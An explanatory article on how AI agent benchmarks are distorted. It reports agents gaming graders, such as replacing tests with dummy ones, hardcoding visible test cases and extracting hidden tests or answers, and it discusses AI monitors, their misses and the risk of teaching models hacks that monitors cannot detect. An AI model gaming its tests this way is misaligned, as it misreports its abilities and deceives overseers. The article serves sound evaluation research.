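| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

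The models differed in how often they looked for exploits and in what they did after finding a possible one. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 52 of the 57 runs in which it attempted one, while the two Claude models did so in 2 of 19. The harness also seems to matter. Among the failed runs that Desai and colleagues examined more closely, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus, a simpler open-source harness.

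If the suite had lacked effective defences and every exploit that GPT-5.5 submitted had worked, the model's success rate would have risen by 26 percentage points. No combination of model and harness exceeded 30% on the suite without exploits.

Some agents turned to exploits after judging the real task too big. On a project that required rebuilding Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that the task was not feasible and began replacing the tests with thousands of dummy ones. In another run, its output described its plan as "a bit of a loophole" and expressed relief that the grading was automated. On a different project, Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of legitimate work before writing a checking program that recognised the visible test cases instead of applying the general rules. This failed because the grader rebuilt its tests from the official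 specification before scoring.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who catch every exploit still have to decide how to count those runs. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In some runs, the model used early submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another task, it recovered hidden source code describing the expected answer.

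| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating implies something different about what the agent could have done honestly. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if those tasks are left out. Counting them as failures implies that the agent couldn't have solved any of them, though it may never have seriously tried. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out implies that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly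 when a task is hard.

Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, so the interval is very wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its usual rule gives the most cautious one, 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's figure and below Claude Mythos's. METR also judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours very hard to believe.

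METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how much agents cheat, so the amount of cheating may partly reflect the test. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Separating the agent from the grader

The most reliable defence is to prevent the agent from reaching the grader. The agent works on one machine, and the testers copy its finished files to another, where the grader runs with tests and answers that the agent has never had access to. Testers can also require structured output. If the grader accepts only a number in a fixed field, the agent cannot add instructions for an AI judge or text that the grader might run as a program.

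Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws in each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again to measure how well the repairs worked. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after this single round of patches.

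The benchmarks that improved tended to have strong isolation between agent and grader, graders that always give the same verdict on the same work, and structured outputs. The experiment compared whole benchmarks, so it can't show how much each feature contributed, but it suggests patches are a poor substitute for isolation. If agent and grader share an environment, blocking one route between them leaves others, and the benchmark's makers may have to redesign it.

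For the four better-designed benchmarks, the team repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A repaired grader must still accept honest work, because a grader that rejected everything would also be impossible to exploit. Benchmark makers can check this by rerunning their reference solutions after every repair.

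Before its release, SWE-Marathon had agents search for exploits, fixed the 12 that were found, and added checks to detect altered tests or forbidden software. Some projects also run without internet access, but that alone would have done little to prevent cheating because all the exploit attempts took place on the agent's own machine.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers can also review transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a run. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it recommends using AI tools to search the transcripts. If an agent hacks 0.7% of its runs, as o3 did on HCAST, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 70% chance of seeing no hacking. She would have to read about 430 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

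METR compared two methods of finding suspicious runs on RE-Bench. Looking for unusually high scores found three real cases of reward hacking, and an AI monitor found four, including two of those three. If the monitor caught the same share of all cases, there were about six in total, one more than METR knew about. The estimate rests on very few cases, and the true total could be higher because subtle hacks may escape both methods. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to check every flagged run.

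*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting shortcuts that a program can monitor, so testers know for certain whether an agent used one. This removes the need for a fallible judge, but it doesn't detect any other shortcuts that agents find.

Developers could also use a monitor during training and penalise the model whenever the monitor catches it hacking. METR cautions that this may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. It prefers using the monitor to find weaknesses in the grader and fixing them, because exploiting them then no longer earns a reward.

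### Why a clean audit is not proof

A failed search for exploits shows only that one searcher, with a certain amount of time and skill, didn't find any. In BenchJack's repair experiments, Claude Code powered both the attacker and the agent that wrote the patches, so the two may have overlooked the same flaws. The zero for WebArena and OSWorld means that this attacker could no longer beat them, but a stronger model or an experienced security researcher still might.

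SWE-Marathon's record of 132 failed exploits is strong evidence, but it has similar limits. If future exploits resembled those 132, each would have less than about a 2.3% chance of succeeding, with 95% confidence. But new models may try something different, and a single general exploit could then pass many tasks. The count also includes only the exploits that the audit detected. An exploit that fooled both the grader and the audit would appear as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They plan to repeat the search for exploits as harnesses improve.

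## What happens when published tasks become training targets

An agent can do every task honestly and still get a misleading score if its developer has prepared it for that test. Publishing the tasks makes this preparation easy, and some of it happens unintentionally. Scores then rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Four routes to a higher score

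A benchmark might consist of 100 bugs from well-known open-source programs. The real fixes are on the web, so a model may have read them in training, which is called contamination. The developer may also train the model on thousands of similar bugs. Its engineers may adjust the harness to suit these 100 bugs, for example by building in the programs' test commands. The developer may also test ten versions of the model and publish only the best result.

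*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it is meant to track. Here the measure is the benchmark score, and the goal is an agent that is good at fixing bugs in general. Each of these ways roughly matches one of the routes.

| Variant | What happens | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest ones | Publishing the best of many attempts |
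| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual link between score and ability breaks down | Tuning the harness to the suite |
| Causal | An intervention changes the link between score and ability | Training on similar tasks |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | Knowingly training on the solutions |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional in skill than in height.

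The extremal variant applies to harnesses that are tuned heavily on one suite. Among ordinary harnesses, one that does better on this suite will probably do better on other bugs too. But once a harness has been adjusted hundreds of times to fit the same 100 bugs, any further gain may come only from the peculiarities of those bugs. The choice of harness can change a score a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a reduced version of the SWE-bench suite of software issues, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with one called CodeR. Much of that difference may be general improvement, since a good harness helps with any bug. Only a test on unrelated bugs could separate general improvement from the effects of tuning.

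Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a teacher whose students take two tests. Students who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The teacher then trains everyone in test-taking skills. Scores may rise on both tests, but a student's score on one is now a weaker predictor of her score on the other.

The variants often occur together, and they match the four routes only loosely. Accidental contamination, for instance, is causal rather than adversarial, because it gives the model a way to pass that doesn't depend on debugging. If a developer notices the contamination and advertises the score anyway, the case becomes adversarial as well.

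### The best of ten attempts

Selection can raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose a developer has ten equally able versions of a model, each with a 30% chance of solving any task, and tests each version once on 100 tasks. The scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of tasks. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect its best version to score 30 + 1.54 × 4.6, or about 37%. On 100 fresh tasks, the same version would again average 30%.

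Luck raises the best score less on a larger suite. With 1,000 tasks, the best of ten would score about 32%. Luck also matters less when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If every version always solves the same 25 tasks, never solves another 65 and solves the last ten half the time, the average is still 30%, but the best of ten scores only about 32%. Versions of one model probably do share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so 37% is closer to the highest score luck could produce than to a typical one. If the versions differ in ability, choosing the highest scorer also brings a real improvement, but its published score will still tend to be too high.

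Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could select scores in this way on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of chatbots. Visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In early 2025, the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

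They also measured the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. A company that published only the higher score would still have moved up several places with the same model. On average, publishing the better of two such scores adds about six points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

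How much Meta gained is unclear. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, and the estimates from their simulations are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the same ranking. Chatbot Arena tests chatbots rather than agents. The study is good evidence that companies run many private trials when the rules permit it, but it can't show how much selection inflates scores on agent suites.

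### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The history of SWE-bench shows how public tasks can lose their value even when their makers are very careful. The original 2023 suite consists of past issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue's description and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's fix works and doesn't break anything else.

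OpenAI used the suite to track its models' ability to act autonomously, which it monitors as a risk, but found many of the tasks unfair. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviews per task, and filtered out 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, contains 500 of the remaining tasks. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original suite. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public websites.

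By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, so it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test accepted only solutions with a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

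The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and corresponds to about 82 of the suite's 500 tasks. If no agent could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the leading models had little left to gain.

Contamination can make tasks with unstated requirements solvable, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced this option.

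OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the suite, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the original fix and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

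The tests prove that all three models had seen part of the suite. The effect on their scores is unclear because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were contaminated. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and memorization may have helped with ordinary tasks as well. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development. This conclusion is convincing for the last few points, which would decide between two leading models, but much less so for the whole rise from 33.2%.

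OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a suite from Scale AI with longer tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the center also moved its public dashboard to the new suite, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

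Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this suite as well and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken.

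Some of these flaws help agents. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the suite was tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. That leaves about a quarter of the tasks with flaws likely to make them unfairly hard. A contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had independently audited the whole suite and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor reported this to the suite's maintainers and got no reply.

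If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no agent could honestly score much above 75%. The best score is 80.3%, so agents passed some of the supposedly broken tasks by a lucky guess, from memory or by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

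In both suites, programmers had written the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask for clarification, so the descriptions often left out things that the tests required. Moving to newer tasks reduced the contamination but not this problem. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models, which would avoid both problems at first but cost much more than collecting old bug reports.

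### Training on similar tasks

Developers can train agents for a test without using its tasks. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University that generates office tasks for agents to practise on. Experts describe how they do a certain kind of job, and an AI agent then searches the web for real files that suit it. The system extracts facts from these files and uses them to write a task, a hidden solution plan and a grader. In one task, a financial strategist must work out from 297 data files which kinds of shares still earn higher returns, and present the findings to an investment committee.

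The team generated 16,665 tasks in 40 fields and had the model GLM 5.3 attempt them. It then trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate GLM's recorded attempts. One was a base model, which had learned from large amounts of text, and the other had also had the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

| Test | Base model (35B), before and after | Assistant model (27B), before and after |
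|---|---|---|
| GDPval, rubric score | 45.5 → 73.6 | 79.4 → 82.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial score | 11.4 → 28.7 | 32.7 → 33.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam, full completion | 3.8% → 12.4% | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| APEX-Agents, full completion | 0.6% → 9.2% | 12.7% → 16.3% |

The base model gained 28.1 points on GDPval and 17.3 on Agents' Last Exam, but a point doesn't mean the same thing on both tests. The GDPval figures are rubric scores on 201 text-only tasks, and the base model already earned nearly half of the available marks before training. Training closed 52% of the gap to a perfect score on GDPval and 20% on Agents' Last Exam, but it multiplied the model's score by 1.6 on GDPval and by 2.5 on Agents' Last Exam. Which gain is larger depends on the measure, so the sizes of the gains alone can't show which kind of work the model learned better.

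Most of the base model's improvement was probably in basic agent skills rather than professional knowledge. It had to learn to use tools, keep working and hand in its files, and practice on almost any office task would teach it that. The assistant model could already do these things, and it gained only 3.0 points on GDPval and 1.2 on Agents' Last Exam. It probably completed three more Agents' Last Exam tasks in full than before, since the percentages fit a set of about 105, and with one attempt per task this could easily be chance. Some of the base model's improvement may also reflect GLM's abilities more than the design of the tasks, because the model learned by copying GLM's work.

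Part of the gain depended on using the same harness for training and testing. The team trained one version of the base model on 8,000 runs recorded in Claude Code and another on 8,000 runs recorded in OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, which the team ran in Claude Code, the base model scored 11.4, the version trained on OpenClaw runs scored 16.1, and the version trained on Claude Code runs scored 24.2. The OpenClaw version gained little more than a third as much as the Claude Code version. On WildClawBench, which the team ran in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw version did better.

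But the training also improved results on APEX-Agents, which were measured in that suite's own harness, one the training had not used. The most favourable reading is that the base model learned general habits of office work along with the conventions of two particular programs. Overlap between the practice tasks and the test tasks could also explain some of the gains, since WorkForge collects its files from the web and part of each test is public. Ruling this out would require comparing the two sets of tasks directly.

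Singh and colleagues saw much narrower transfer when they trained models on data from Chatbot Arena. They kept the total amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but scores on other tests improved little. Training for a test can therefore improve the score without improving much else, though this result comes from chat, where pleasing voters may be a separate skill.

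### The case for teaching to the test

Training agents on a benchmark's tasks does harm only if those tasks differ from the real work. If a benchmark contains thousands of varied, realistic tasks, no agent can memorise its way through them, and the easiest way to score well is to become good at the work. A developer that trains its agent on realistic accounting tasks makes it better at accounting, which benefits customers even if the score no longer measures anything precisely.

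The assistant model's behaviour after WorkForge training supports this argument, because it checked more and got fewer numbers wrong, which an employer would welcome in any job. It spent 16.2% of its tool calls looking for evidence in its files, up from 5.9%, and its reasoning after a failed tool call became about four times as long. It also met 72.8% of GDPval's criteria on numerical accuracy, up from 64.6%.

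After training on 1,000 examples that the team selected using both a test program and an AI judge, the base model scored 22.1 on Agents' Last Exam. It scored about 15 when the team used only one of the two checks. One would expect this difference if accurate grading in training teaches real skills.

Benchmarks have also directed effort towards useful abilities, as Sun and colleagues argue using the example of ImageNet. Despite its flaws, SWE-bench Verified gave developers a reason to work on repairing real software, and OpenAI still says it was a strong signal of progress in its early period.

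Theory doesn't rule this out either. Manheim and Garrabrant note that students who have practised test-taking skills aren't necessarily worse off, even if their scores have become less informative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Such a gap exists in a suite where one trick earns full marks on every task, and is much less likely in a suite of varied tasks with sound graders.

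This is a good argument for training on similar tasks, but a weaker one for the other routes. A better harness may be useful, but a memorised fix won't help with a new bug, and publishing the best of ten scores doesn't improve the model. The argument also depends on the tasks being realistic and varied, and most current suites leave out clients and changing requirements. An agent trained on them may get better at the rest of the job without getting better at handling either.

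Even when training on published tasks improves an agent, customers still need to know how good it has become, and that requires testing it on new tasks. Accounting examiners likewise set new questions, even though trainees can learn a great deal from past papers.

### Keeping tasks private

The most direct protection against contamination is a held-out set, which developers can't train on because they never receive it. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and uses them for official scores. The other ten are public as examples. About 90% of the task versions in Agents' Last Exam were unpublished in June 2026, including 1,017 that had passed all checks.

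Keeping tasks private makes it much harder to memorise solutions or tune a harness to individual tasks, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing which results to publish. A developer that can test ten versions on 100 private tasks and publish only the best score gains just as much from luck as it would on public tasks. The developer also learns from each round of testing which version to keep, so over many rounds its models can become adapted to tasks the developer has never read.

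Private tasks can also leak more directly, because testers usually have to send them to the servers of the company whose model they are testing. On Chatbot Arena, companies that hosted their own models could collect every prompt the site sent them. Singh and colleagues found that running three model versions instead of one raised the share of prompts a company could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. On the Remote Labor Index, a company could record the briefs and input files in the same way, but not the professionals' finished work, which the agent never receives. Testers can forbid companies to keep or train on this material, but outsiders can't easily check whether the companies comply.

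Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. Outsiders could read the SWE-bench Pro tasks and run the tests, so they were able to show that many tasks were flawed. On the Remote Labor Index, they can examine only ten projects. If 10% of all the projects had a serious fault, there would be a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen ones had none. Independent auditors could examine the private projects under a confidentiality agreement, though more people could then leak them.

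Whoever holds the private tasks has considerable power over the results. Scale AI helps run the Remote Labor Index and Snorkel AI helps fund Agents' Last Exam, and both companies make their money from data for AI. That doesn't mean either has misused its position, but readers could not tell from the published scores if an organisation had given one developer early access or let it run more private trials than its rivals. Chatbot Arena shows that unequal treatment can develop gradually even in a project with academic origins. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

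### Rotation, fresh tasks and comparisons

Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old public ones. This rotation would let outsiders eventually inspect each batch and give developers less time to adapt to it. But it would also use up the private tasks. The 1,017 that have been checked could replace the 150 public ones six times, after which experts would have to supply more.

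Rotation also makes scores from different periods harder to compare, because a new batch of tasks may be harder than the last or, as with version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, apparently easier. Testers can correct for this by running a few older models on every new batch, at extra cost. If an unchanged model scores five points higher on the new tasks, those tasks have probably raised a newer model's score by a similar amount.

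Tasks written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, even if they are public. But the next model may train on them, and good tasks take a lot of work to make. OpenAI collected about 5,100 individual reviews for SWE-bench Verified, and roughly one in six of the tasks that passed review still turned out to be seriously flawed.

For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends easier precautions: putting them behind a password and marking them with "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to find the tasks and remove them from their training data. Both help only if developers cooperate. They would also have done little for SWE-bench, because the original fixes are part of the open-source projects.

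A suite with both public and private tasks allows a more direct test for contamination and tuning. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that scores much higher on the public tasks has probably benefited from their being public. The comparison would be reasonable on Agents' Last Exam, because Sun and colleagues found its public tasks representative of the whole collection. But for a model that scores around 40%, chance could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between the 150 public and 1,017 private tasks, so smaller effects from contamination would go unnoticed. On the Remote Labor Index, the comparison would be almost useless, because even an agent with a 15.8% automation rate would complete only one or two of the ten public projects.

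Testing several generations of models makes the comparison more convincing. Suppose a model from before the suite's release scores the same on both sets, while a newer one scores ten points higher on the public set than on the other. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain that gap, since it would have affected the older model too.

None of these measures addresses selective reporting, which requires rules about what developers may keep secret. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. In the example of equally able models with a true pass rate of 30%, the best of three would score about 34% on average, instead of 37% for the best of ten. Publishing every score would be more effective than the limit, because readers could see all ten results,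 which would average close to 30%. Developers would have to accept public scores for their failed versions, and they could still avoid the rule by testing privately on their own copies of a public suite.
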